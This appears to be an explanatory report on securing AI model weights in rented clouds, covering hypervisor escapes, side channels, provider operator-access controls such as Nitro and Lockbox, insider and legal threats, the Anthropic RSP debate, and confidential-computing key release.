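Even a segment with no managed databases or notebooks depends on virtual machines, and the smaller ones often share a host with other customers' machines. The hypervisor keeps them apart mainly by controlling memory addresses. The operating system inside a virtual machine, or guest, translates each program's addresses into addresses that look physical to it. The processor then translates those into real locations in the host's memory, using a table that only the hypervisor can edit. As long as no entry in a guest's table leads to another guest's memory, the guest cannot address that memory. The hypervisor also divides up time on the processor cores, and the host passes network packets and disk requests between the guests and the physical devices.

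This separation can fail because of a software bug or a side channel in the processor. A bug in the hypervisor, or elsewhere in the host's operating system, may let a guest read the host's memory or run programs on the host, which puts every other guest at risk. A side channel can leak data even when the address tables are correct, because guests share caches and other parts of the chip. An attacker in one guest can infer another's data by timing operations.

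AWS and Google use hypervisors based on KVM, which is part of the Linux kernel. Azure uses Microsoft's own hypervisor, Hyper-V, so a flaw in KVM doesn't affect it directly.

### Software flaws that expose the host

In November 2026, researchers at the security firm Terra Security showed that a guest on DigitalOcean, a smaller cloud provider, could read about 127 GB of its host's memory. According to The Hacker News' *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory* (2026), the attacker needs full rights inside a guest, which any customer has. The host must have an AMD processor and allow nested virtualization, which lets guests run their own virtual machines. On their own server, the researchers also changed 32 bytes of the host kernel's memory.

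The 127 GB could have included other customers' data, but the only content The Hacker News describes is the host kernel's version string. Many other providers were safe because they had not enabled nested virtualization on AMD hosts. The article doesn't list AWS or Google as either safe or vulnerable.

DigitalOcean patched its hosts without any action from customers, but the mistake had been in the kernel for almost four years, since a security fix in 2022, and nobody has published a way to detect past attacks. For a model developer, 127 GB is about a sixteenth of the 2 TB checkpoint, or roughly thirty decrypted shards, and could easily include all 500 data keys.

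A month earlier, Paulos Yibelo of the security firm pwn.ai reported PwnEscape, a flaw in the Linux kernel's networking code. He found it in a hacking challenge run by Vercel, a web-hosting company that sells sandboxes for running untrusted code. Vercel puts each workload in a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reports that each specially made packet sent from a sandbox could return about 32 bytes of the host's memory. A data key is 32 bytes long, so a single packet could in principle return one.

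Yibelo demonstrated this leak on Vercel's live service. He crashed hosts and took control of one only in his own laboratory. According to Vercel, none of the findings hackers submitted involved access to its customers' data.

Vercel runs its sandboxes on whole physical servers rented from AWS. The vulnerable kernel was therefore on a host Vercel managed, and the leak did not cross the boundary AWS puts between its own customers. Vercel warned that almost every large cloud relies on the same layer of Linux, but the demonstration did not test whether AWS's or Google's own hosts were vulnerable.

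Such flaws used to be rare, at least in public. jake (2021), in *An EPYC escape*, quotes the researcher Felix Wilhelm, who believed he had published the first escape from KVM that did not rely on bugs in its supporting programs. In the second half of 2026, one appeared nearly every month:

- In July, Januscape, a KVM flaw that had existed for 16 years. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Cybersecurity Announcement* warned that demonstration code was already public.
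- In August, Zapscape, which let a guest run commands on the host with full rights, according to the cloud security company Aviatrix.
- In September, a flaw on hosts with ARM processors, which The Hacker News' *New Linux Kernel Flaw Gives ARM64 KVM Guests Read-Write Access* (2026) covers.
- In October and November, PwnEscape and the DigitalOcean flaw.

At least three of the five require nested virtualization, so the segment's small machines are safer on hosts where the provider has switched it off.

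AI tools may explain part of the increase. Yibelo said OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reasoning in his search. However, *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026), a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis, found no statistically significant rise in published Linux kernel flaws overall by August. Researchers may instead be paying more attention to KVM.

### Leaks through a shared processor

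The best evidence of a side channel between customers on a major cloud is the L1TF Reloaded attack, made public in August 2025. Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues report in *Rain* that they tested it on Google Cloud and AWS with both companies' permission. The attacker needs an ordinary virtual machine on the victim's host, which must have an older Intel processor. The attacker does not need to know what software the host or the victim runs.

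On Google Cloud, the attacker obtained the private encryption key of a web server in another virtual machine. The attack succeeded in 25 of 28 runs and took 14 hours on average, although a single run could take days. On a host the team had deliberately made busy, all ten runs succeeded, in about 15 hours on average.

The team attacked only its own machines, on hosts it had reserved. AWS and Google confirmed that shared hosts use the same hardware and software, so the attack would have worked between two ordinary Google customers.

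On AWS, the same attack revealed only non-sensitive data about the host, because AWS's hypervisor keeps guests' memory out of the host's address tables. *Amazon EC2 defenses against L1TF Reloaded*, written by Saidi for AWS, also says that customers' data was not at risk. The team did not test Azure, but warned that other providers using these processors could be vulnerable.

AWS and Google have since patched the specific weakness the attack used. Google also added a broader protection that keeps sensitive memory out of the hypervisor's normal reach, and paid the team more than $150,000. Neither company's monitoring noticed the attack during several months of experiments, so the lack of known thefts by this method is weak evidence that none has happened.

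The attack reads about one byte a second. At that speed, copying the 2 TB checkpoint would take 63,000 years, but copying one data key would take half a minute and copying all 500 (16 KB) about four and a half hours, plus the time needed to find them. The speed at which a key can be stolen is a reason to give each shard its own, since a thief who gets one key can then decrypt only 4 GB, and only with a copy of that encrypted shard.

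Side channels leak data faster where the separation between customers is weaker. *Remote-Timer-as-a-Service* (2026) describes an attack on Cloudflare Workers, a service that runs many customers' small programs inside shared processes. The attacker could read another customer's login token at up to 12 bits a second, 360 times faster than in earlier work. Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had used the attack. Services of this kind are poorly suited to programs that handle data keys.

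The most recent warning, from November 2026, is about three flaws in AMD's "Turin" processors. Google had already blocked attacks between virtual machines, and between a virtual machine and its host, according to The Hacker News' *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (2026). But one program may still be able to infer another's data inside the same virtual machine. The affected machine types include G4, which has graphics processors. Customers have to install an operating system patch and then stop and start the machine, because a reboot isn't enough.

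AMD had earlier said these processors were immune to two of the three flaws. Google's bulletin covers only its own cloud, so it doesn't show whether AWS or Azure machines needed the same protection.

| Case | What the attacker obtained | Did it cross between customers? | AWS, Azure and Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-99312 | 127 GB of host memory at DigitalOcean | It could have; no customer data reported | AWS and Google unclear; Azure does not use KVM |
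| PwnEscape | About 32 bytes of host memory per packet at Vercel | No customer data shown | Servers rented from AWS, but the host software was Vercel's |
| AMD Turin | No known attack | Google had blocked this route | Google affected inside a virtual machine; the others unclear |
| L1TF Reloaded | A web server's private key | Yes, between the researchers' own machines | Google exposed; AWS leaked only host data; Azure untested |

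### Renting the whole machine

The simplest remedy is to avoid sharing machines with other organisations, which RAND's SL3 already requires. A developer can meet this requirement in three ways.

A whole-host instance is a virtual machine that takes up an entire server. The provider's hypervisor still runs underneath, but no other customer can attack it from the same server. Instances with eight accelerators usually take up the whole server, so developers who use them get this protection without asking for it.

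A dedicated host is a server that the provider reserves for one customer, who can divide it into virtual machines. AWS and Google told Hertogh and colleagues that dedicated hosts differ from shared ones only in how virtual machines are placed on them. The hypervisor therefore has the same flaws as on a shared host, and an intruder on one of the developer's virtual machines could use those flaws to attack another on the same host. A notebook server for researchers should not be on the same dedicated host as a machine that decrypts checkpoints.

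With bare metal, the customer runs an operating system directly on the server, without the provider's hypervisor. The developer then has one less large program to trust, but has to keep the host's software up to date. Bare metal also doesn't remove the risks of sharing a machine if the customer runs many people's code on each server, as Vercel did.

Whole-host instances for the accelerators and dedicated hosts for everything else are probably the best choice for most developers. Bare metal makes more sense for a team that already maintains its own operating system and has a particular reason to distrust the provider's hypervisor.

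None of the three options protects one program from another inside the same virtual machine, where the AMD leak remains. Saidi repeats AWS's advice to put separate workloads in separate machines or similar compartments. The loading program should therefore not share a virtual machine with code researchers have downloaded.

Developers are most likely to forget the smaller machines on shared hosts. They include:

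- machines that join the pieces of a training checkpoint or reduce its weights to four bits
- machines with one accelerator that test a compressed version of the model
- transfer machines that send checkpoints to a second cloud
- the key manager's proxy, if it runs in the cloud, and the deployment pipeline's build machines, which may never hold weights but have keys or rights that lead to them

A few dedicated hosts could hold all of these. They cost more than renting small machines separately because the developer also pays for unused capacity, but the extra cost is tiny compared with that of the accelerators.

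Even when a customer rents a whole server, the provider controls its firmware, and the server connects to storage and a network fabric that other customers may also use. Modern network cards can themselves be computers. Nvidia's BlueField card, for example, has its own processor, memory and operating system, and often enforces the network rules that separate customers.

Nanos and colleagues explain that BlueField's default mode trusts whoever administers the server, which on bare metal is the customer. A customer who can reach the card's operating system could alter the network rules, and the changes would remain after the provider wiped the server's disk for the next customer. The testers found at least one server that allowed this. A developer who rents bare metal should ask whether the provider blocks access to the card and reinstalls its software between customers.

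### Tests of smaller AI clouds

Between April and July 2026, SemiAnalysis tested 32 clusters from 25 providers, mostly "neoclouds", smaller companies that specialise in renting out AI accelerators. It mainly looked for outdated software and wrong settings, and found serious failures in the isolation between customers.

At one provider, customers shared the software that manages a cluster, and much of it was more than two years out of date. In one afternoon, the testers built an attack that could run code in another customer's environment, and they demonstrated it on a second account of their own. The other customers on the same equipment included a company that runs AI models for the public.

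Another provider had given its monitoring dashboard a key that could read the logs and performance figures of every customer, including banks and a national intelligence agency.

Two further cases involved InfiniBand, a fast network that connects the machines in a training cluster. It separates customers with partition keys, which control which machines can communicate. One provider had left the default partition active, so the testers could list 532 machines and connections, including some belonging to other customers. On the other cluster, they could see 80 machines, although their own four could not reach each other. Seeing a machine's name does not by itself let someone read its memory, but a training cluster sends weights across this network.

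The tests also included Azure, which passed all four version checks in one comparison, while a low-rated provider failed all four. Another Azure environment had an Nvidia driver older than the recommended minimum.

Hyperscalers probably handle basic security better than the neoclouds tested. Only a handful of those neoclouds had an automatic system for following security bulletins, and many of the others patched monthly or less often. The testers knew of only one neocloud that paid outsiders for reporting flaws, while Azure and Google offer six-figure rewards.

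The tests cannot show how large the difference is. SemiAnalysis does not name the vulnerable providers or publish a failure rate for each type of company. A version check on Azure reveals little about how well its hypervisor separates customers, and the testers who examined containers did not try to break out of the virtual machine underneath. At least one provider said it had handed over its cluster in a rush, before finishing the setup. Hyperscalers have also had severe failures, such as CosmosEscape, which a test of rented accelerators would not have found.

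Leading AI developers already act on some of these risks. According to Nanos and colleagues, they rent bare metal from neoclouds and generally give the provider's staff only read access. But on one of the clusters with faulty partitions, the provider held a single key that gave full rights on every machine without a password.

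## What the provider's staff can and cannot do

A cloud provider's staff repair servers, install updates and answer support tickets, and some of that work brings them close to customers' data. Operator access is any technical means by which staff can read that data. A single key to every machine, like the one SemiAnalysis found at a neocloud, gives staff nearly the broadest operator access possible. Azure, AWS and Google Cloud restrict their staff much more tightly, through rules against reading customers' data, requirements for customer approval and, in some places, designs that give staff no tool for reading it.

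### Rules and approvals

A rule against accessing customer content leaves staff with the tools to do so. It depends on honest employees, logs and the fear of dismissal. Google's Access Transparency strengthens such rules by giving customers a log of what Google's staff did with their content and the reason for each access. A developer who finds an unexplained entry for the bucket holding its model checkpoints can demand an answer from Google, but only after someone has read the file.

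An approval makes staff wait for the customer. On Azure the feature is called Customer Lockbox, and it works roughly like this:

1. A Microsoft engineer working on a support ticket finds that the repair requires access to customer data and asks for it through Microsoft's internal system.
2. If Microsoft's own checks allow the request, Lockbox forwards it to the people the customer has chosen as approvers.
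3. If one of them agrees, the engineer gets access for a limited time. If nobody answers within four days, the request expires.

Google's Access Approval is similar, and Key Access Justifications applies the same idea to encryption keys. Customers have to switch these features on, and each covers only certain supported services.

Microsoft's and Google's tools for approving or logging staff access have exceptions, which both companies publish. Microsoft does not send a Lockbox request in an emergency such as a major outage, when an engineer comes across customer data by accident while troubleshooting, or when a government makes a legal demand for data. Google's log omits accesses that the law forbids Google to disclose and accesses that do not target a particular customer's content. Access Approval has the same exceptions, and Google can also bypass it to deal with an outage.

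| Control | What happens when staff want to read data | Main documented gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Google Access Transparency | Google records the access and the reason | Accesses Google may not disclose; accesses not aimed at one customer |
| Google Access Approval | The customer must agree first | The same, plus outages |
| Azure Customer Lockbox | The customer must agree first | Emergencies; accidental exposure; legal demands |
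| AWS Nitro | Staff have no tool for reading it | Covers virtual machines and encrypted disks; disks left unencrypted are outside it |

The accidental exposures are probably harmless for weights. Microsoft's example is an engineer who captures network packets while looking for a fault, and the packets of a checkpoint download are encrypted. The emergency exception is more worrying, because an operator who can declare an emergency, or persuade a colleague to declare one, may not need the customer's consent. Because of the legal exception, requiring the customer's approval does not protect against a provider acting under a legal order.

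An approver also has to understand the request. A developer whose model is down for thousands of customers will be inclined to approve whatever the support engineer asks for, and probably can't tell which commands the repair needs.

### How Nitro removes the login

On an ordinary server, an administrator with full rights over the hypervisor can read the memory of every virtual machine. AWS designed its Nitro System to have no such administrator. AWS introduced Nitro in 2017, and every virtual machine type launched on its EC2 service since early 2018 uses it.

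Nitro has three main parts. Separate cards with their own processors handle networking, storage and overall control of the server. A security chip checks the server's firmware at startup and protects it from unauthorised changes. The hypervisor is a deliberately small program that does little more than divide memory and processor cores.

An AWS engineer who has to do maintenance on the host running the loading machine can't log in to it, because the host has no login. The engineer instead gets a short-lived token, valid only for certain machines and commands, and sends a command to the Nitro Controller, which AWS describes as the only outward-facing management interface on the server. The controller checks the token, logs the request and carries out one of a fixed set of actions, none of which returns the contents of memory or of an encrypted disk. Quotas limit how many machines one operator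 can affect in a given period.

AWS's *Passive communications design* explains that Nitro's components never initiate connections in production and only listen for commands and return results. A component that opened an outside connection would stand out.

AWS states that no operator can bypass these limits, even one with the highest privileges. It also promises in its service terms for all customers that its staff cannot access what a customer keeps on a Nitro virtual machine. A developer could sue over a breach of that term, but a lawsuit would not recover the weights.

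The design requires AWS to give up the usual emergency shortcuts. In return, a rogue operator should be able to do about as much harm as a small hardware failure. The loading machine might go down, but the weights would not leave it.

### What NCC Group reviewed

In the last quarter of 2022 AWS hired NCC Group, a British security consultancy, to examine these promises. Redford (2023), in *Public Report*, announced the result in May 2023. The review covered seven claims, which Liguori, in *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities*, sets out for AWS:

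- No employee has a way to log in to the host.
- No management interface can read customer content on the host.
- No employee has a way to read customer content on the host's own storage or on encrypted disks.
- No employee has a way to read encrypted data as it crosses the network.
- Using the management interfaces always requires authentication and permission.
- AWS always logs that use.
- Hosts run only tested and signed software, which an authorised deployment service installs. No employee can put code on a host directly.

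NCC Group concluded that the design fully supported all seven claims. According to the French edition of its report, *Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System* (Redford and Kuan, 2023), the reviewers interviewed several experienced Nitro engineers, including the lead engineer, and read design documents, some of which AWS let them see only on its own system. They did no hands-on testing and did not examine in detail how AWS had built particular components. NCC Group therefore could not confirm that what AWS had told it was accurate or that the real system matched the design.

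The scope was also narrow, covering only the management interfaces, how AWS develops and deploys them, and the employees who use them. It excluded the parts a dishonest insider would want to tamper with: the hypervisor, the cards with their firmware and software, the EC2 control services in general, and physical security.

For a model developer, the largest gap in Nitro's promise may be that it does not cover the control plane. Nitro stops an operator from going through the host to read the memory of a machine that is loading the weights. But the control plane can snapshot a disk or change who may use a role, and it accepts such requests from anyone it identifies as the customer. An insider who could forge the developer's identity could therefore make them without touching the host. Nitro's promise also does not cover S3, where the checkpoint spends most of its time. Client-side encryption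 is the stronger protection there.

Redford and Kuan add that their findings give no assurance about later changes to the technology or to company policy, whether voluntary or compelled. AWS as a company can change the fixed set of commands by signing new software, but a lone engineer can't, because changes need review by colleagues and pass through several separate checks.

Part of the argument for Nitro, made by NCC Group, is that AWS's staff have no reason to want customers' data and that AWS's business would suffer if they got it. This is convincing for a hospital's patient records but less so for the weights of a leading model, since Amazon also sells its own models.

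Nitro is still the best-documented restriction on staff among the three clouds' ordinary virtual machines. The L1TF Reloaded attack got only non-sensitive data from an AWS host, which is some hands-on evidence for one part of it. However, Hertogh and colleagues tested what another customer could do, and an employee starts from a different position. The 2023 review is also getting old, though conference slides by AWS (2026) still present it as independent validation, next to a newer AWS paper on the software that separates virtual machines.

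### Mantle and the model owner's weights

When a developer offers a model through Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for running other companies' models, the model runs on machines in an account that Bedrock owns. The developer cannot set the machines' network rules or decide who may assume their roles, so the security of the weights depends on how AWS runs the machines.

AWS responded in late 2025 with Mantle, the software that runs the models. AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle*, a December 2025 blog post, describes how Mantle applies Nitro's approach to a whole service. AWS installed no remote login tools anywhere in Mantle, not even a serial console, and software updates can run only with a valid signature. According to AWS's *Endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock*, all Bedrock models now run on Mantle, whichever of the two web addresses a customer uses. AWS's *Try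 the new console experience in Amazon Bedrock* lists the latest GPT and Claude models among them.

AWS's promise concerns users' data. AWS says its operators cannot access "any customer data, such as inference prompts or completions", and that the model's owner can't see that data either. Fröhlich and Söldner, in *AWS Sovereign Cloud*, also describe the promise as covering inputs and outputs. The Mantle post mentions weights in only one sentence, which says that the services handling them are also backed by signed measurements from NitroTPM, a security module that records what software a machine has started.

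Blocking operator logins probably protects the weights as well as the prompts, because an operator who can't log in to a machine can't copy anything from it. But this covers only the machines that run the model. The post does not explain who can read the weights before they reach Mantle, who holds their encryption keys, or whether the owner can check the signed measurements. If only AWS checks them, they can help AWS catch a rogue engineer, but the owner can't use them to verify anything.

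In 2024, AWS published three goals for AI infrastructure. The first, according to AWSInsider (2024), is to make it impossible for the operator to reach customers' data, such as model weights. A developer negotiating a Bedrock contract could ask AWS to include that goal and extend it to stored copies and the keys.

### Cases where staff were the weak point

Customers' own mistakes cause far more known breaches than providers' employees do. In 2019, a former AWS employee stole data on about 100 million Capital One customers through a badly configured firewall in the bank's own tenancy. People sometimes cite this as an insider attack on AWS, but the thief had left the company years earlier.

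There are real cases of insider abuse, though. In 2010 Google dismissed an engineer who had used his position to look into teenagers' accounts. In 2019 US prosecutors charged two former Twitter employees with using internal tools to collect information on users for Saudi Arabia. Twitter is not a cloud provider, but a state could recruit a cloud provider's employee in the same way, and the employee's activity would look like normal work in the company's logs. In 2024 prosecutors charged a Google engineer with stealing files about the design of the company's AI supercomputers. According to the indictment, he pasted material into a notes program on his work laptop, turned it into PDFs and uploaded those to a personal account. The information belonged to Google rather than a customer, but a provider that has trouble protecting its own AI secrets from its staff may also have trouble protecting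 its customers' secrets.

Microsoft used engineers in China to help maintain the US Department of Defense's cloud systems, according to *A Little-Known Microsoft Program Could Expose the Defense Department to Chinese Hackers*, a ProPublica report (Dudley, 2025). The rules barred these engineers from accessing the systems directly, so Microsoft employed "digital escorts", people in the United States with security clearances. An engineer explained what needed doing, and the escort entered the commands.

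Many escorts knew much less about the technology than the engineers they supervised. A command that installed a back door could have looked to them like any other repair. Dudley did not report that anyone had stolen data this way. Microsoft said within days that it would stop using engineers in China for the department's systems.

The escorts were a weaker control than they appeared, because the cleared person who stood between the engineer and the data at every step often couldn't judge the work they were approving. Customer Lockbox puts the developer's approver in much the same position. Nitro does better because it limits which commands exist instead of relying on a person to recognise a bad one.

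### Legal orders

Governments can also compel a provider to help them. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American providers must hand over data they possess or control, wherever they store it, and a court can forbid them to tell the customer. If the customer encrypts the weights client-side and keeps the keys outside the cloud, the provider can hand over only encrypted shards from storage. Running models are harder to protect, because a government might order the provider to change its software. Britain made a similar demand in early 2025, when it secretly ordered Apple to provide access to users' encrypted backups. Apple instead stopped offering its strongest backup encryption in Britain. A compelled change to Nitro is the sort of event that NCC Group said its review could not cover, and the customer might never hear of it.

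### Could an executive order the weights copied?

A provider could also decide to take the weights without being ordered to. In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that Anthropic had promised protection against this and could not deliver it. He was writing about the company's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which ties safety measures to what its models can do. Under ASL-3, the security standard then in force, Anthropic promised to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", and it listed corporate espionage teams among the attackers.

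Amazon, Google and Microsoft all host Claude, and Habryka argued that each could field such a team on a senior executive's orders. The team would have almost unlimited physical access to the servers and could alter the access logs, or redirect a new Claude machine to a server it had prepared. He thought taking the weights from there would not be very difficult. He objected that Anthropic was not doing what its policy promised, but he did not call its choice of hosts especially reckless.

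Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in every environment where it ran its models, including clouds, and had made no exceptions. He could not discuss particular partners. In a later email, he pointed Habryka to an update of 14 May 2025 that removed "sophisticated insiders" from the standard.

Holden Karnofsky, who works on the policy at Anthropic, also said that the update put Habryka's scenario out of scope. He doubted that the providers had teams for stealing from their partners, or that executives would back such a theft, at least until AI was far more capable. At this level of capability, he was mostly concerned about terrorists acting alone or in small groups.

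A commenter, apparently Nova DasSarma, argued that being near a server does not mean having access to its data, and that a well-built cloud stops individual operators from bypassing its controls even inside the data hall. The commenter gave Nitro as the example and cited NCC Group's findings. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, has introduced DasSarma as Anthropic's lead systems architect.

Habryka answered that attackers with unlimited access to hardware have a very long record of success. He pointed to a paper by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs on what data centres would need to withstand such attacks, and took it as a sign that existing ones did not meet that standard. He thought a mildly sophisticated team with free access to a typical rack running Claude could get the weights.

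#### What the policy promised

The policy defined a sophisticated insider as one who has, or can request, "access to systems that process model weights". A technician who services a provider's servers meets the access condition, but the dispute is over whether the technician is an "insider" at all. Karnofsky pointed to a US government definition of insider threats that supported a broad reading of the word. Habryka had asked between five and fifteen people, and none had read it that way.

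Habryka has the stronger argument here. The policy's list of attackers mentioned "internal employees", and a separate passage required Anthropic to document how models would meet the standard in a partner's environment. Both suggest that by "insider" the drafters meant the company's own staff. Habryka also estimated that the broad reading would extend the exemption to 2,000 to 3,000 people, when readers had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky disputed this and said that he had thought of sophisticated insiders as people with authorised access to the weights themselves, most of whom worked at Anthropic. He did not know why the policy was worded differently.

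That narrower definition weakens Karnofsky's first answer, because it does not exempt a data centre executive who has no authorised access to the weights. He accepted this later in the exchange, saying that he counted partners' employees with physical access but no authorised access among the attackers in scope. His impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against them, though he said he did not know all the details of how the company had vetted its partners' controls.

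#### Where the weights run

Habryka reasonably inferred from the long list of cloud regions offering Claude that the weights were in many ordinary data centres, and Clinton did not deny it. Another commenter objected that the weights probably ran in locked-down hardware environments, and that the same providers also run clouds for top-secret US government data. But a provider's ability to build a top-secret site is little evidence about the sites where it runs Claude for the public. AWS published its description of Mantle a month later, which made the situation on AWS somewhat clearer.

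#### Whether an executive could do it

Nitro protects well against a technician who acts alone, but poorly against an executive who can order a change to Nitro. The people who write, review and sign the software would have to carry out that order, and any of them could refuse or disclose it. An executive might find it easier to use a small team with physical access. AWS's *Nitro System security in context* describes strict controls at its data centres' perimeters and doors, but AWS runs those controls too.

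#### Whether physical access is enough

NCC Group excluded physical attackers from its review, so its findings do not show that Nitro can resist someone with physical access to the server. There is some evidence for Habryka's position in the Unmitigated Risk blog post *Smaller, Provable, and on Hardware You Own and Operate*, which argues that hardware protections cannot change the fact that the provider possesses the machine. The post cites TEE.Fail, an attack that used physical access to defeat such protections.

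Still, nobody in the exchange demonstrated an attack on a server running Claude. The team would have to find the right machines among many. In the 2 TB example, the weights are spread over eleven accelerators in two machines, and the accelerators' memory is hard to tap because it sits in the same package as the chip. The weights are probably easier to capture during loading, when the decrypted shards pass through the host's ordinary memory. Extraction therefore looks feasible for a well-funded team with time to practise on its own hardware, and the provider has plenty of it. But the evidence does not show that the team could do it "without too much difficulty".

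#### Whether anyone would try

Habryka estimated a chance of about 6 percent that Amazon, Google or Microsoft would think such a theft worth attempting in the following year. If that figure held for five years, the chance of at least one attempt would be about 27 percent. The estimate is one person's guess, and Habryka described the scenario as not particularly likely.

Critics replied that the theft would be a felony and that getting caught would cost far more than the weights were worth. Habryka compared it to Volkswagen's emissions fraud, which had also looked irrational from the outside. He imagined a time when 30 percent of Microsoft's share price depended on having the best model, stealing weights would raise the chance of having it by 10 percentage points, and the risk of getting caught was below 10 percent. The expected gain would then be 3 percent of the company's value. At a 10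 percent risk of getting caught, the theft would pay only if exposure cost the company less than 30 percent of its value. This calculation leaves out the executives' risk of prison.

Stealing a customer's weights still looks like a bad bet for a company with a large cloud business, because every other customer would hear of it. This commercial interest is probably the main thing protecting running weights from providers today. It could weaken if the best model's lead over the next became worth more to a provider than its customers' trust.

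#### The policy since then

Karnofsky said he would push for clearer wording in the next version, and he then led the work on it. His *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) introduces a policy built around a published roadmap, regular risk reports and a move towards outside review. The policy drops some older requirements that he thought had distorted the company's safety work. He also wrote that he now had a better sense of how hard it is to protect weights from the strongest attackers.

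This makes provider staff a question for the risk reports rather than the policy's definitions. A useful report would separately assess the risks from a lone operator at a provider, a technician with physical access and an executive who orders a theft, because Nitro and similar designs protect well only against the lone operator.

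## Keeping weights encrypted while they are in use

Client-side encryption stops protecting the weights once a program decrypts them to run the model. Confidential computing is meant to protect them at that stage, using hardware that keeps memory encrypted or isolated from the machine's operator while a program runs. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP do this for whole virtual machines. In both, the processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor never receives, so provider staff who copy the memory from the host should get only encrypted data.

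Large models run mostly on accelerators, which need their own protection. The policy blogger elsiejang1 writes in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that Nvidia's H100 was the first graphics processor with a confidential mode, which shipped in July 2023. The next generation, Blackwell, also encrypts traffic between accelerators that share a model.

### From start-up to decrypted weights

Suppose the developer wants to load its 500 encrypted shards on a rented machine without trusting the provider. Before the loading program gets any keys, it has to present a hardware-signed attestation of its identity.

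1. The host starts a protected virtual machine from the developer's image, which contains an operating system and the loading program. The processor computes a measurement, a fingerprint of what it loaded. Changing a single byte of the image would change the measurement.

2. Each accelerator starts in confidential mode and opens an encrypted session with the virtual machine. It also produces a signed report on its own firmware and settings.

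3. The loading program creates a temporary pair of keys, whose private half never leaves protected memory. It gets a random number from the verifier, the program that will judge the reports. The processor then signs a report containing the measurement, its firmware version, whether debugging is on, the random number and a fingerprint of the temporary public key.

4. The verifier checks that the signatures lead back to Intel or AMD and to Nvidia. It compares the contents with the values the developer has approved. The random number stops anyone from reusing an old report.

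5. If everything matches, the key service unwraps the data keys and encrypts them with the temporary public key.

6. The loading program downloads the shards and decrypts them in protected memory. It encrypts them again for the trip to the accelerators, which decrypt them on arrival.

If K is the processor's signing key, m the measurement, v the firmware version, d the debug setting, n the random number and P the temporary public key, the report is:

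R = Sign(K, [m, v, d, n, Hash(P)])

For shard number i, the key service returns the data key in this form:

Eᵢ = Encrypt(P, Unwrap(M, Wᵢ))

Only the program with the private half of P can decrypt Eᵢ, so the provider learns nothing by intercepting it. This method of releasing keys comes largely from Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design paper *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025).

The H100 leaves weights unencrypted while it uses them, but it blocks outside access to the memory that holds them. This is a reasonable substitute for encryption because that memory is hard to tap.

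### Who runs the verifier and the key service

To take the provider out of the trusted base, the developer or an independent organisation has to run both the verifier and the key service. A provider that runs the verifier can approve any machine it likes, and one that runs the key service can unwrap the data keys without an attestation. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places for the key service:

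| Place | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's key service, in the developer's account | Little work; it may already support attestation | The provider, or anyone who can edit the key's policy, can unwrap the data keys |
| A machine the developer controls, possibly on another cloud | Nobody at the provider can change the policy | The developer must secure the service and check attestations correctly |
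| Inside the protected machine | The master key never leaves protected memory | Some protected machines have no lasting storage, so a restart can lose the key |

For the first option, Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an intruder who has taken over the developer's AWS administrator account. The intruder finds the encrypted weights in a bucket, edits the key's policy and decrypts the weights, no matter how strict the original attestation rule was.

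A machine under the developer's control is therefore the better choice for most developers who distrust their provider. It can use an external key manager, but the key manager has to check the attestation itself rather than rely on the provider to do so. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also suggest keeping the key service offline except when a model needs to load. A machine that runs for months needs its data keys for only a few minutes, so this would remove most of an attacker's opportunities.

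Moving these two services out of the cloud still leaves a lot to trust:

- **The chip makers.** Intel or AMD and Nvidia design the hardware, write its firmware and protect the keys behind its signatures. Anyone who gets a signing key can forge reports.
- **The developer's image.** An attestation proves which program is running but not that the program is safe. A flaw in the operating system or a software library could still let the weights out.
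- **The people who approve measurements.** One of them could approve an image that uploads the weights to a stranger.
- **The virtual machine's start-up firmware.** The provider may supply this. The processor measures it, but the developer needs to know what the firmware does before approving the measurement.

A reproducible build reduces the risk from a compromised build machine. Two people compile the image separately from the same source code and compare the results, which should be identical. Developers also have to withdraw approval from old images. If an image has a known flaw and the verifier still accepts it, an intruder can start the old image, exploit the flaw and collect the data keys.

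### What the design paper guarantees

The design assumes that an attacker controls everything outside the protected machine, including the host and the storage buckets. The provider must therefore guarantee that the hardware isolates memory, measures software correctly and keeps its signing keys secret. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that AWS, Google Cloud and Azure make "some of the guarantees", but don't specify which provider makes which.

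The paper covers only inference, meaning the use of a finished model. It does not cover training, fine-tuning, research on a model's internals or stray backups of the weights. It also leaves out the links between accelerators, although the 2 TB model needs eleven accelerators in two machines.

For an accelerator without a confidential mode, the paper suggests attaching it to a protected virtual machine and blocking everyone else's access to it. Data then travels to the accelerator unencrypted, and the paper acknowledges that this approach is "not airtight".

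Confidential computing is one of RAND's requirements for SL4, but a developer who turns on confidential mode today may still be well short of that level. RAND also calls for a key that exists only inside the protected hardware, and for protection against physical attacks, which it found lacking in accelerators in 2024.

### Nvidia's division of roles

Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model*, part of its 2026 reference architecture for running proprietary models on other organisations' machines, assigns each party certain controls and lists what that party should not have:

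| Party | Controls | Should not have |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Weights, image contents, rules for releasing the key | Access to the customer's infrastructure, stored data or logs |
| Enterprise data owner | Who may use the service, what it may log | Unencrypted weights, model keys |
| Platform operator | The host, its firmware, the network, starting the virtual machine | Unencrypted weights, model keys, decrypted memory |
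| Confidential-computing software provider | Attestation tools, start-up code for the image | Model keys, unless it also runs a trusted key service |
| Application developer | The gateway, user permissions, handling of prompts | Unencrypted weights, model keys |
| Key-release authority | Approved values, the verifier's rules, the key service | Administration of the host or virtual machine |

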